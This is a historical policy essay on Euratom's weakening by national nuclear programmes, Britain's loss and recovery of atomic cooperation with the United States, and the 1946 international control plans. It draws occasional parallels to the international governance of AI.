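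Orgel was meant to avoid this quarrel. The reactor would use natural uranium as fuel, heavy water to slow the neutrons and an organic liquid as coolant, a combination that the members had hardly studied. Jules Guéron, Euratom's research director, wanted to leave proven reactors to national ventures and have Euratom concentrate on types like this one. The policy kept Euratom from competing with its members, but it also left Orgel without customers. When Euratom presented the project to industry in October 1965, the companies had made their basic investment decisions years before. Only one consortium, which had built Orgel's experimental reactor, answered the 1967 call for prototype designs. France had meanwhile blocked an agreement with the United States on the technology, because it did not want to give away Europe's lead in heavy water. Ministers abandoned Orgel in June 1969.

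The fast breeder, a reactor that produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes, had better prospects. According to *How (Not) to Build a Fast Breeder Reactor within Euratom*, a conference paper on the French and Italian industries, the Commission tried until 1969 to have a 1,000-megawatt breeder built under Euratom, but Italian, French and West German electricity companies decided to build it outside the organisation.

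France gained little from its own choice of reactor. In 1969, after de Gaulle left office, it gave up natural uranium as too expensive, and its national electricity company turned to American technology.

### Hirsch, de Gaulle and the veto

Étienne Hirsch, a French disciple of Monnet, became president of the Euratom Commission in 1959. In 1961 France was obstructing Euratom's inspections of French nuclear installations, and Hirsch took the matter to de Gaulle. By Hirsch's account, which Guzzetti quotes, de Gaulle told him that France would give nobody information on national defence, "and especially not" Euratom. Hirsch replied that the treaty expressly allowed the Commission's request. De Gaulle answered that France now had a great programme of atomic arms and secrets to protect.

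After the meeting, de Gaulle asked when Hirsch's term would end and dictated a note that it should not be renewed. Pierre Châtenet, a Gaullist, replaced Hirsch in January 1962. Deschamps instead attributes the breach to Hirsch's approach to the United States on his own initiative, which offended de Gaulle. Both disputes may have contributed, and both concerned whether Euratom could act without a government's permission.

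Guzzetti thinks the affair established a national veto over every important decision of Euratom's Council, where the governments voted. Governments could already veto research money, because the treaty required ministers to adopt research programmes unanimously, according to *Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, a summary by CORDIS, the European Union's research information service. Hirsch's removal mattered more for the rest of Euratom's work, because it showed later presidents what could happen to them if they enforced the treaty against a large member.

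### No third plan

In 1964 the Commission asked for another 50 million units of account, mainly because prices had risen. Foreign ministers replaced the usual science ministers at the decisive meeting in May 1965 and argued about what Euratom was for. France accused it of wasting money on minor projects and of giving out contracts by fair return. West Germany objected to French-style state control. Italy and the Benelux countries wanted to build American reactors quickly, which were then the cheapest.

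The ministers granted 5.5 million of the 50 million and required Euratom to get its spending approved every month, so it could not start anything new. In 1967 they merged its Commission with those of the Common Market and the Coal and Steel Community. The second plan ended that year with no successor, and Euratom continued on an interim budget.

Robert Galley, the French minister for scientific research, told his colleagues on 28 November 1968 what France would still support. His fairly long list included fusion, biology, plutonium and even Orgel, but he wanted fast reactors studied at Cadarache, a French national centre, and at Karlsruhe, not at Ispra. He said the whole list would need only 35–40% of the research centres' staff. Gérard doubted this because developing breeder reactors and fusion still required an enormous amount of work, which he thought cuts would simply delay.

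The ministers agreed on a stopgap on the night of 20 to 21 December. For 1969 Euratom would have 120 million francs for a joint programme and another 120 million for a supplementary programme that the five other members would pay for. By Gérard's figures, the total was just over half the second plan's average of about 455 million francs a year, and the joint programme, which all six supported, was about a quarter of that average. Jean Rey, president of the merged Commission, refused to lay anyone off until the ministers adopted a longer programme, which they did only in February 1973.

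The supplementary programme kept some work going. For example, the Netherlands and West Germany jointly paid to run the reactor at Petten. The programme also let members choose which projects to fund, so they could now stay in Euratom without sharing the whole cost.

### Two ways to enrich uranium

Enrichment looks like the clearest case of reciprocal hedging, in which members start or enlarge national programmes because others have done so. The plant that France built at Pierrelatte, in place of the joint one, used gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter uranium-235 crosses slightly faster. It began operating in 1967 and served the armed forces almost exclusively. (Deschamps writes that Pierrelatte developed a reactor, but it was an enrichment plant.)

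On 25 November 1968, news emerged in The Hague that West Germany and the Netherlands had joined Britain, which was not a member of Euratom, to develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. At the time, French officials were studying a civil plant to enrich uranium by diffusion, beside the military one, and some Italians wanted a diffusion plant too. Gérard expected the centrifuge to make diffusion obsolete and to make a bomb cheaper for any country with uranium ore. He was angry that members could join outsiders in such a project without asking Euratom.

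West Germany was working on centrifuges long before France's military plant at Pierrelatte produced its first output, although the order of events suggests that the centrifuge partners were responding to France. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, records that the engineer Gernot Zippe worked in the United States from 1958 to 1960 while the Americans exchanged results with the German company Degussa and the German atomic ministry. American experts around 1960 considered West Germany's centrifuge programme the "most extensive and most complete" in the world, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents. In 1964 the West German government set up a state company to develop an economic centrifuge for industrial use. The programme may still have been a reaction to French plans, which also predated the plant, but West Germany had sufficient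 reason to pursue it without them, because it was buying light-water reactors and needed fuel that a French military plant would not provide.

Britain's reasons had more to do with France. *Spinning into Europe* (2002), a study of official documents on the centrifuge project, argues that the British government limited the partnership to West Germany and the Netherlands to undermine France's leading role in Europe and its relations with Bonn. De Gaulle had vetoed Britain's entry into the Common Market in 1963 and 1967. The British were therefore responding to French policy in general, and would probably have done so without Pierrelatte.

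The absence of a joint plant explains the two programmes better than the idea that one provoked the other. The centrifuge venture was also a smaller joint project, not a national programme. Its partners signed a treaty in March 1970 and set up the company Urenco. In 1973 France, Belgium and Italy founded a rival, Eurodif, with Spain and Sweden, which were outside Euratom. Eurodif's diffusion plant opened in 1979. Western Europe then had two competing enrichment consortia, each of which included some of Euratom's founding members.

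### Was Euratom failing anyway?

Cheap oil removed much of Euratom's original purpose. After the Suez crisis, three experts commissioned by the governments proposed that the six countries build 15 million kilowatts of nuclear capacity within ten years. But oil then became plentiful and cheaper, and by 1968 the six had only about 2.3 million kilowatts. Cheap oil explains why few companies wanted a European reactor, but not why governments kept nearly all their research money at home, because their nuclear budgets were rising while oil was cheap.

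American reactors are a stronger rival explanation. General Electric and Westinghouse offered designs already on the market, and European firms could build them under licence. Orgel would probably have lost to them even if all six governments had supported it, since France's own natural-uranium reactors lost to them too. Yet the split into national markets made American competition harder to meet. In 1968 the six had almost as much nuclear capacity in operation as the United States, but only about 6,000 megawatts under construction or on order, compared with 60,000 in America. Communauté européenne blamed scattered national programmes for wasting money and preventing a common nuclear market.

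West Germany's economic liberalism limited what Euratom could do. The West German government disliked public control over the supply of nuclear fuel and considered Euratom's support for power stations a hidden subsidy. But it spent $133 million on nuclear work itself in 1964 and founded a state centrifuge company the same year. It evidently objected more to intervention from Brussels than to intervention in general. Guzzetti thinks West Germany gained more than any other member from Euratom and its agreements with the United States. In 1969 the electrical companies Siemens and AEG merged their nuclear businesses into KWU, which became the Community's largest nuclear company. A member can evidently benefit from a joint body while its national programme makes that body less important.

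The treaty asked the Commission to collect details of national research, reduce duplication and fill gaps, but it had no exclusivity rule, and the Commission could not make a government or company change its plans. Deschamps points to the treaty as a cause of Euratom's weakness, though he goes slightly too far in saying that it provided for neither the pooling nor the coordination of nuclear research. The treaty's weakness is not really a separate cause, because it reflected the national programmes that already existed. France had insisted on its defence exemption, and none of the six had been ready to give up its civil programme.

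*How (Not) to Build a Fast Breeder Reactor within Euratom* emphasises how uneven the members' industries were, which made it hard to agree on any common design. *Rethinking Nuclear Integration*, a related conference paper, adds that a joint nuclear policy would have required integration in other areas first, and objects to calling Euratom a failure. That objection is reasonable for research, but as an industrial project Euratom missed its main goal. It would probably have missed it even without national programmes, because oil was cheap and American reactors were for sale. The national programmes do more to explain why Euratom lost authority and was left with the research that members did not want to do themselves.

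### Why fusion research and inspections survived

Fusion research aims to release energy by joining light atomic nuclei in a very hot gas, or plasma. Euratom's fusion programme survived the crisis even though its members ran their own fusion laboratories throughout. Donato Palumbo, the Italian physicist who ran the programme from September 1958, wanted Euratom to coordinate the national laboratories and help pay for them, so he chose not to concentrate the work in the Joint Research Centre.

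Euratom supported national fusion research through association contracts, under which its staff joined a national project and it paid on average about 40% of the cost. The first, in 1959, was with the French atomic energy commission's laboratory at Fontenay-aux-Roses. An Italian laboratory joined as a French subcontractor, but the Germans, who were probably ahead of France in fusion, refused to be subcontractors. Euratom then made direct contracts with each laboratory. By the end of 1962 it had five contracts in four countries, and the laboratories' directors met regularly to coordinate the work. Curli (2022), in *The Origins of Euratom's Research on Controlled Thermonuclear Fusion*, credits the contracts with creating a European community of fusion scientists.

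This arrangement avoided most of the conflicts that damaged the reactor programme. Researchers could stay in their own laboratories, and each country with a contract received money for work on its territory without Euratom having to build a new centre there. No member had a fusion reactor to sell, so none had a national product to protect. Fusion was also cheap. The second plan gave it 31 million units of account, about 7% of the total.

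National rivalry prevented a more ambitious joint fusion programme. *Fusion divided* (Hof, 2025) describes a 1958 plan for joint fusion research by Euratom and CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva. Britain, a member of CERN but not of Euratom, wanted to limit the plan to an informal survey, and other countries outside Euratom also resisted. The scientists exchanged reports for several years but set up no joint programme, and Britain built a national fusion laboratory at Culham, near Oxford. Military secrecy also limited cooperation. The three leading fusion powers, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, had declassified the main methods of holding plasma with magnets, but they kept fusion by laser or particle beam secret because it was close to the physics of hydrogen bombs.

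Culham signed its own association contract in 1973, after Britain joined the Community, and later became the site of the Joint European Torus (JET), a large experimental machine that no single laboratory could have built. Governments argued about the site until October 1977. Euratom agreed to pay 80% of the construction cost, the host country 10%, and the associated laboratories the remaining 10%. JET guaranteed its scientists the right to return to their home laboratories with their pensions and promotion prospects intact, which solved a problem that had troubled the Joint Research Centre. The machine produced its first plasma in 1983, on time and within budget.

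Euratom's inspections of nuclear material survived because they did not require any member to close a laboratory or share a design, and because France wanted them to continue in West Germany even while it obstructed them at home. The United States had also agreed to let Euratom check that American enriched uranium was used peacefully, so members needed the inspections to get that fuel. A paper from the early 2000s in the collection of the Laka Foundation, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy, notes that the Euratom treaty has no end date and that governments had never changed its substance.

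## Britain, which gave up its own atomic programme and was shut out

Euratom's larger members kept their national programmes, but Britain gave up its own in 1943, when it merged its atomic bomb project, code-named Tube Alloys, into the much larger American one. The United States stopped supplying information when the war ended, and in August 1946 Congress made most such sharing a crime. Britain then built an atomic bomb and a hydrogen bomb by itself, and in July 1958 the two countries signed an agreement that restored close cooperation.

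### How Britain lost its lead

In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two émigré physicists at Birmingham University, worked out that a moderate amount of uranium-235 would make a powerful bomb. The Maud Committee, a group of senior scientists, reported in July 1941 on how to build one and thought it might be ready by the end of 1943. Winston Churchill and his military chiefs accepted the plan by September. That made Britain the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb, according to the historian Andrew Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*.

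On 11 October 1941 President Roosevelt suggested that Britain and the United States coordinate their work or carry it out jointly. Churchill wrote in the *Statement by Prime Minister Attlee and Former Prime Minister Churchill on the Atomic Bomb* (1945), which the British government issued on the day it announced the bombing of Hiroshima, that the two sides then joined all their efforts. Brown writes that the British showed no enthusiasm because they thought they were ahead. Brown's version is more convincing, since the two governments would hardly have needed a formal agreement in 1943 if they had already merged their projects.

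Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser, argued for a British enrichment plant just before the Maud report appeared. He warned that whoever owned one could dictate terms to the rest of the world. He was "very much averse" to putting himself completely at a neighbour's mercy, however much he trusted him.

Britain lacked the means to do what Cherwell wanted. A year after the Maud report it had neither the steel nor the skilled workers for even a pilot enrichment plant, and German bombers could reach any site it chose. The Americans had meanwhile expanded their research into the Manhattan Project, which the US Army ran. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of Tube Alloys, called Britain's early research "a dwindling asset". Britain, which had held back from a joint project less than two years earlier, now asked to join one, but the Americans had become reluctant to let British scientists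 in. The standoff lasted until August 1943.

### What the two leaders agreed in secret

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* on 19 August 1943. They agreed that neither country would use the bomb against the other, and that each would need the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to pass information to third parties. Churchill left the president to decide Britain's share of any industrial benefits after the war. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would settle the programme of work and allocate scarce materials.

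The terms restricted the sharing of information about large plants more than the sharing of research. Committee members and their immediate technical advisers could discuss everything, and other scientists could exchange research freely with colleagues working on the same part of the project. The committee would approve arrangements for sharing information on the design, construction and operation of large plants case by case, as far as these helped to finish the bomb quickly. Britain therefore had no clear right to the plans of an American plant once the war was over.

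In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a memorandum at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. It said that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat unless both agreed to end it. Brown writes that Roosevelt never disclosed it to any member of his government. When he died in April 1945, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for one. Churchill enclosed a photograph of the text with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

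The British were hardly more open with each other about the Quebec Agreement. Hansard (1954), the official record of Parliament, shows that Churchill accepted in the Commons on 13 April 1954 that the War Cabinet had learned only that some agreement existed. Neither Parliament nor Congress had ratified the agreement, because neither had seen it.

### The cut-off of 1945 and 1946

The Americans stopped sharing information with Britain before Congress acted. *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an extract from Truman's memoirs, summarises a cable from Clement Attlee, who had become prime minister in July 1945. Attlee recalled that when the war ended, the Americans had told the British that supplies of information must stop until the two governments made new arrangements. He went to Washington to make them, and on 16 November 1945 he, Truman and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, signed a memorandum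 calling for "full and effective cooperation".

The phrase led to a dispute when the British asked for help with a plutonium reactor. Truman replied on 20 April 1946 that he would not have signed the memorandum if anyone had told him that it obliged the United States to help build another atomic plant. He thought the words covered only basic science, according to a State Department summary by Arneson, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Attlee answered on 7 June that Britain had helped the American project in the "confident belief" that it would have free access to what the Americans learned. The Quebec Agreement supports Truman's position on reactors, but the Hyde Park memorandum supports Attlee's.

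American officials also worried that they would have to register a new agreement with the United Nations, where talks on international control of atomic energy were about to begin. The Canadian member of the committee sided with them on this point. Acheson (1946), in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, reported that Attlee had asked King to take a strong line on the meaning of the November memorandum.

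Britain's plans for a national programme gave the Americans another reason to withhold the joint project's results. The British government had announced that it would build large reactors to produce plutonium, and the British had said they expected to use the project's results at home. The American members doubted whether they should help to put such reactors in a country so exposed to attack.

Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* on 1 August. Americans and Britons called it the McMahon Act, after Senator Brien McMahon, who had introduced the bill. It classed as "restricted data" everything about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. Anyone who passed on such data to give a foreign country an advantage could go to prison for 20 years, or be sentenced to death if they also meant to injure the United States and the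 jury recommended it. Officials could not exchange information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

Roosevelt's promises could not prevent this because they were executive agreements, which a president makes without a vote in Congress and which Congress can override in American law by passing a later act. Section 8 of the 1946 Act allowed exceptions for treaties that the Senate had approved and for agreements "hereafter approved by the Congress", but only if they were made after the Act became law. The Quebec and Hyde Park agreements predated the Act and had neither form of approval. When Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, complained in June 1947 that the United States had not kept to them, the American ambassador replied that the law bound his government (Douglas, 1947, *The Ambassador in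 the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*). A government that joined an AI project in the United States relying only on a president's signature would run the same risk.

### Would Congress have spared Britain if it had known?

Churchill later told the Commons that he had shown Senator McMahon the Quebec Agreement at the British embassy in Washington on 8 January 1952 (Hansard, 1954). In the debate of 5 April 1954, he quoted the senator's reply: "If we had seen this agreement there would have been no MacMahon Act" (Hansard, 1954). Churchill blamed Attlee for not confronting the Americans with the agreement in 1946. Attlee asked how he could have known that the US government had not told its own senators. Herbert Morrison, Attlee's former deputy, added that publishing a secret agreement without the Americans' consent would have been a breach of faith.

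McMahon's private remark, made more than five years after the Act, is weak evidence of what Congress would have done. In public he said only that Congress might now rethink the matter. Better evidence comes from 1947, when the administration had to tell Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that Britain held a veto over the use of the bomb and was receiving half the uranium from the Belgian Congo. The administration then consulted the committee and reopened talks with Britain, mainly to get more of the uranium. The disclosure did not lead Congress to relax the Act. Legislators in 1946 were also reacting to a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which had become public that February. If they had known of the agreement, they might have written in an exception for Britain, but Truman's own officials would still have opposed handing over reactor plans.

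### The uranium Britain traded away

Britain had no atomic programme to use as leverage after the cut-off, so it could not threaten to finish a bomb soon. No court or committee could make the Americans keep their word. Britain did have uranium ore, under an arrangement of July 1946 that split new supplies equally between the two countries. It had no large reactors yet, so its stocks grew far beyond its needs while the American plants ran short.

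The two governments reached a settlement on 7 January 1948. The United States got most of the new ore, and Britain ran its stocks down to what its current work required. The Quebec Agreement lapsed, and with it Britain's right to be asked before the United States used the bomb. In return, Britain received information in nine agreed areas, as far as American law allowed. Arneson concedes that the Americans gave less than the British wanted.

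A junior partner without a programme therefore had a little leverage, but it got little for a material the Americans badly needed. Britain might have bargained harder if it had had its own reactors waiting for the ore, but it is doubtful that it could have built them. Attlee told Truman that Britain had voluntarily given up atomic work at home during the war, but Anderson had advised Churchill that the necessary construction was out of the question. The realistic alternative to merging Tube Alloys was a small research effort without any plant.

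### Britain's own bombs

The British government began contingency planning for plutonium production in September 1945. At a secret cabinet committee in October 1946, two economic ministers, Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, opposed a British bomb because of its cost, according to History Today's *First British Atomic Bomb Test*. Bevin insisted that Britain must have one with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it", though Brown places the remark in January 1947. On 8 January 1947 a committee without the main economic ministers approved the weapon, after Bevin argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly.

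This programme replaced a partnership that Britain had already lost, so at first it was hardly insurance. But British governments kept asking for full collaboration while they built the bomb, and they told the Americans about the programme through the Combined Policy Committee. When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he wondered whether the ability to make bombs might be enough, and said that Britain "should have the art rather than the article". Cherwell soon persuaded him otherwise.

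On 3 October 1952 Britain exploded a bomb aboard a frigate, HMS *Plym*, off north-western Australia, just over seven years after the first American test and three years after the first Soviet one. Churchill told the Commons that he had been astonished to find that the government had spent "well over £100 million" without Parliament's knowledge (Hansard, 1952). The figure probably covers much more than the bomb. Duncan Sandys, the minister of supply, had said in a written answer that he could not separate the cost of the first weapon from that of general atomic research and development (Hansard, *Atomic Weapon Tests*).

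The Americans moved ahead again in November 1952, when they set off a thermonuclear explosion, the kind that powers a hydrogen bomb. Churchill's cabinet approved a British hydrogen bomb in July 1954, hoping to restrain the United States as well as deter the Soviet Union. Britain first tested one successfully in November 1957.

### What British scientists brought home

About two dozen British scientists worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the American bombs. One of them, William Penney, later led the design of the British bomb. Another, Klaus Fuchs, became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. After Britain's 1952 test, a member of parliament suggested that Penney could not have made the weapon without his experience in American laboratories, and Churchill did not dispute it.

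Britain's designers had already seen one bomb through to completion, but their experience was mostly in design and could do little to speed up the production of plutonium. The Quebec Agreement had rationed information about production plants, and Truman refused to supply it. Production seems to have set the pace. The first of Britain's two plutonium reactors, at Windscale in north-west England, did not start until October 1950, three years and nine months after the decision to build the bomb. The test followed two years later.

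A comparison with France also suggests a modest saving of time. Britain took about seven years from its first plans for plutonium production to its first test, and France took about eight from its five-year plan of 1952. But the two countries differed in money and urgency, and France also had a few veterans of the joint project, including Jules Guéron, who had worked at its Montreal laboratory. Britain's hydrogen bomb took only three years and four months from approval to a successful test, but the wartime project probably mattered less to it than the staff and plants Britain had built up since 1947.

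Fuchs had also given the Soviet Union material from Los Alamos on the atomic and hydrogen bombs, and Brown thinks this largely explains how the Soviets could test an implosion bomb in 1949. That test prompted Britain to press for complete collaboration, including on weapons. Fuchs's exposure in February 1950 ended what little chance the proposal had.

### Did the bomb buy Britain's way back in?

American cooperation did not grow in step with the British programme.

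| Date | What the United States allowed or proposed | Britain's programme at the time |
|---|---|---|
| **August 1946** | No sharing of restricted data | Plutonium reactors planned |
| **January 1948** | Information in nine agreed areas | Bomb approved a year earlier |
| **October 1951** | Some sharing of restricted data, under strict conditions | Reactors running, first test a year away |
| **February 1954** | Sharing the use and effects of weapons with allies, but not how to make them | Atomic bomb tested, hydrogen bomb not yet approved |
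| **July 1958** | Exchange of nuclear weapons technology and materials, and transfer of some weapon parts | Hydrogen bomb tested |

The best evidence that the programme helped is in American law. Under a clause in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the president may transfer non-nuclear parts of atomic weapons to another nation only if it "has made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". Britain could not have met that condition without a weapons programme. The clause comes from an amending act of 1958, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal law. The act became law on 2 July (*Hearings on Amendment to Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, 1958), and Britain and the United States signed their Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. This time Congress also saw the terms, because Eisenhower (1958) submitted the agreement to both houses.

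Britain's atomic weapons had already led to some cooperation with the United States. In the summer of 1956 the US Air Force decided to share part of its target planning with the Royal Air Force, whose new bombers were entering service with a few atomic bombs. The Suez crisis then interrupted talks between the two air forces.

The first test, however, achieved much less than Churchill had expected. In October 1952 he predicted that it would lead to a much closer exchange of information, but eighteen months later he had to tell the Commons that no agreement existed on the design or production of weapons. The U.S. Congress (1951) had begun to loosen the law a year before the test, and Eisenhower's proposal of February 1954, reported in the N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Atom Laws*, was for America's allies in general.

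The breakthrough came after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October 1957 and Americans suddenly felt vulnerable. Harold Macmillan, the new prime minister and a wartime friend of Eisenhower's, wrote to him proposing that the two countries pool their efforts. Before the end of the month, Eisenhower promised closer collaboration. Britain's first successful hydrogen bomb test came about two weeks later, so it cannot explain the promise, though it may have affected how much the Americans then handed over.

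France tested a bomb in 1960 and never obtained an agreement as comprehensive as Britain's. A national programme was thus a condition of being readmitted, but the timing depended on what the Americans feared and whom they trusted, and Britain waited almost twelve years after the McMahon Act.

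## The 1946 plan for an international atomic authority

In March 1946, five American consultants proposed that an international authority should own every large reactor of the kind Britain wanted to build. Truman refused to help Britain build one the following month. The consultants' plan would also have barred states from mining uranium, enriching it or making plutonium. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented a tougher version that June, and the Soviet Union would not accept it. The United States and the Soviet Union both continued their bomb programmes throughout the talks.

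### Why the consultants gave up on inspection

The consultants worked for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, head of a public power authority, and their leading physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report. It started from the most common idea of the time, which was to outlaw the bomb, let each country run its own atomic industry, and send inspectors to check that nobody cheated.

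The consultants unanimously rejected a system that relied on inspection. Peaceful and military atomic work involve the same steps for much of the way, so an inspector at a permitted plant would have to work out what its owner meant to do with the product. By one estimate, a single gaseous diffusion plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters and accounts. Inspectors would also have to keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. The consultants doubted that able people would want such a job. They also thought that an agency that did no research would soon know less than the engineers it was checking, and might not recognise a new kind of factory.

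The consultants also feared that the system would encourage cheating. If rival countries all ran plants that they could convert to making bombs, each would suspect the others, and that suspicion would be a strong reason to start a secret programme. This was an early account of reciprocal hedging. To prevent it, the consultants proposed taking the plants out of national control.

### Making the plant itself the violation

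An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would have a monopoly on four activities:

- mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium, a metal that can be turned into bomb material with the help of uranium
- enriching uranium
- running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it
- research on atomic explosives

States and companies could do other atomic work, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine or running small research reactors, though some of it would require a licence.

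The monopoly would greatly simplify the inspectors' job. If states were allowed to mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors who found a mine would have to follow its ore through a refinery, a reactor and a chemical plant to learn whether any of it ended up in a bomb. Under the monopoly, they would need to know only whether the mine belonged to the Authority. Barnard and colleagues called the opening of any other mine a "red light", because governments could act on it without waiting for proof of misuse. The warning would also come early, since mining is the first step towards a bomb.

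The argument depends on a material that every bomb programme needs and that has few other uses. Uranium was such a material in 1946, because no other natural substance could sustain a chain reaction, rich deposits were scarce and industry used very little of it. In an AI agreement, chips or large training runs would have to take uranium's place.

The consultants admitted that a cheat might camouflage a plant or hide it in a remote place. But they thought nobody could conceal a programme big enough to matter, because it would involve so many difficult steps between mine and bomb. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might then ask the government to let inspectors in.

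The plan's weakest technical point was "denaturing", mixing reactor fuel with another form of the same element to make it useless for bombs. The consultants wanted to let states and companies produce about half of all atomic power, using denatured fuel. They thought a state that diverted the fuel from one large reactor would need two or three years to make a few bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the 1940s negotiations written for people working on AI and other new technologies, consider denaturing a speculative fix that never worked out. Without it, the Authority would have had to run those reactors too, or rely on the kind of inspection the consultants had rejected.

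### Insurance inside the joint project

The plan allowed for distrust among its members. The consultants expected that any country could overpower the Authority's guards and seize the plants on its territory. They therefore wanted the charter to spread plants and stockpiles among several countries, so that if one country seized its share, the others could do the same. In 1946 all the large plants were in the United States, so the consultants wrote that other countries could rely only on America's peaceful intentions or on "secret atomic enterprises of their own".

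Spreading the plants among several countries would limit what a cheat could gain, but it would also bring every host closer to a bomb. In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech to the Commission, Baruch (1946) estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, while one that seized a working plant might need 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Suppose five countries have plants and one of them seizes its own. The other four can start making bombs too, so the cheat's lead is only the time they take to react plus whatever it gained from secret preparation. But by Baruch's estimate, all five are now about a year from a bomb, rather than several years.

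### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman appointed Baruch, a financier, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch kept the idea of an international monopoly on the most dangerous work but wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a penalty. Baruch wanted to remove that veto in atomic matters.

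Baruch also loosened the rules on ownership. The consultants wanted the Authority to do all uranium mining itself, but Baruch said the form of control should depend on the deposit. Zaidi and Dafoe interpret this as handing mining and refining to private industry. Baruch still argued that any dangerous operation outside the Authority would be an unmistakable danger signal. That argument would be weaker for mines if private companies could legally run them, because inspectors would again have to check whether permitted mines were diverting ore.

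The veto attracted more attention than ownership did. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called Baruch's clause "unrealistic". Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, argued in September 1946 that the veto was meaningless here, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, even with war. Wallace was probably right, but Baruch had made so much of the issue in public that he had little room to compromise.

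Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* based on atomic energy. According to a press report in the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, the convention would require states to destroy their existing bombs within three months and pass laws to punish violators within six. Gromyko wanted to keep the veto and leave atomic industries under national control. According to a newspaper report in Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a committee of the Commission at the end of July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

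The Soviet position softened slightly that autumn, according to the historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a Wilson Center paper that draws on Stalin's papers. On 12 October a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned the government that it appeared to oppose all verification. On 9 November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, though within the Security Council system.

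On 30 December 1946, the Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to a New York Herald Tribune article in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The proposals then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto them. By early 1947 the plan had no real chance, though debate continued into 1948.

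### Who would have to go first

Any agreement would have taken years to carry out and might have collapsed at any time, leaving each side with whatever it had not yet given up. Even a government that liked the final result therefore had to consider what position it would be in if the process stopped halfway.

Barnard and colleagues applied this test to their own country. They wanted a plan under which the United States would still be relatively secure if everything failed. The Authority would first take control of raw materials, then of production plants and finally of explosives. The United States would release its secrets in a similar order:

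1. During the talks, it would explain enough theory for delegates to judge the plan.
2. Once the Authority existed, it would hand over most of the remaining science.
3. When the Authority was ready to produce material, it would supply the engineering know-how.
4. At the last stage, it would reveal how to build a bomb.

Acheson's committee estimated that the first release of information might save a well-equipped country up to a year on a five-year bomb programme. It left open when America would stop making bombs, and stressed that America need not stop even when the Authority began work.

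| | First steps | When America stops making bombs | What America keeps if the plan fails early | What the Soviet Union keeps if the plan fails early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Barnard and colleagues** | Survey and control of uranium | At a later stage, not specified | Bombs, plants and most know-how | Some American theory, but less secrecy about its uranium |
| **Baruch** | Survey and control of uranium | Once controls and penalties work | Bombs, plants and most know-how | Some American theory, but less secrecy about its uranium |
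| **Gromyko** | A ban, then destruction of bombs within three months | At once | Plants and know-how, but no bombs | Its secrecy and its own programme |

Wallace compared the American offer to a card game. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and American ignorance of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could stop after the survey having given up very little. The Soviet Union could not take back the information it had revealed.

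Gromyko's proposed sequence would have shifted the risk to the United States, which would have lost its bombs before it had any reliable way to see what the Soviet Union was building. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a scientific adviser to the French delegation, puts the American stock in mid-1946 at only about half a dozen bombs, and the United States would have kept the means to make more. But the US government had rapidly demobilised its conventional forces and was counting on the bomb to deter the Soviet army in Europe.

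Smaller steps might have helped, such as the United States dismantling a bomb or two for each Soviet region that inspectors surveyed. Goldschmidt points out that the United States had so few bombs that it could not have hidden many, so the Soviet Union could have had some confidence in the count. Soviet secrets were harder to reveal in stages, because an inspector who found the main Soviet bomb project would have learned most of what the Americans wanted to know in a single visit. Zaidi and Dafoe see this as a basic obstacle to arms control, since inspection thorough enough to reassure one side can expose the other to attack.

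American officials also disagreed among themselves about the stages. A State Department plan of December 1945 would have let one stage begin before the previous one was complete. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, left key passages about stages out of the proposal he presented in Moscow that month. This upset Truman, and Byrnes later had to put them back. The UN resolution that created the Commission required each stage to succeed before the next began. A strict sequence favours whichever side makes its main concession last, and under both American plans that was the United States.

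### Two programmes that never paused

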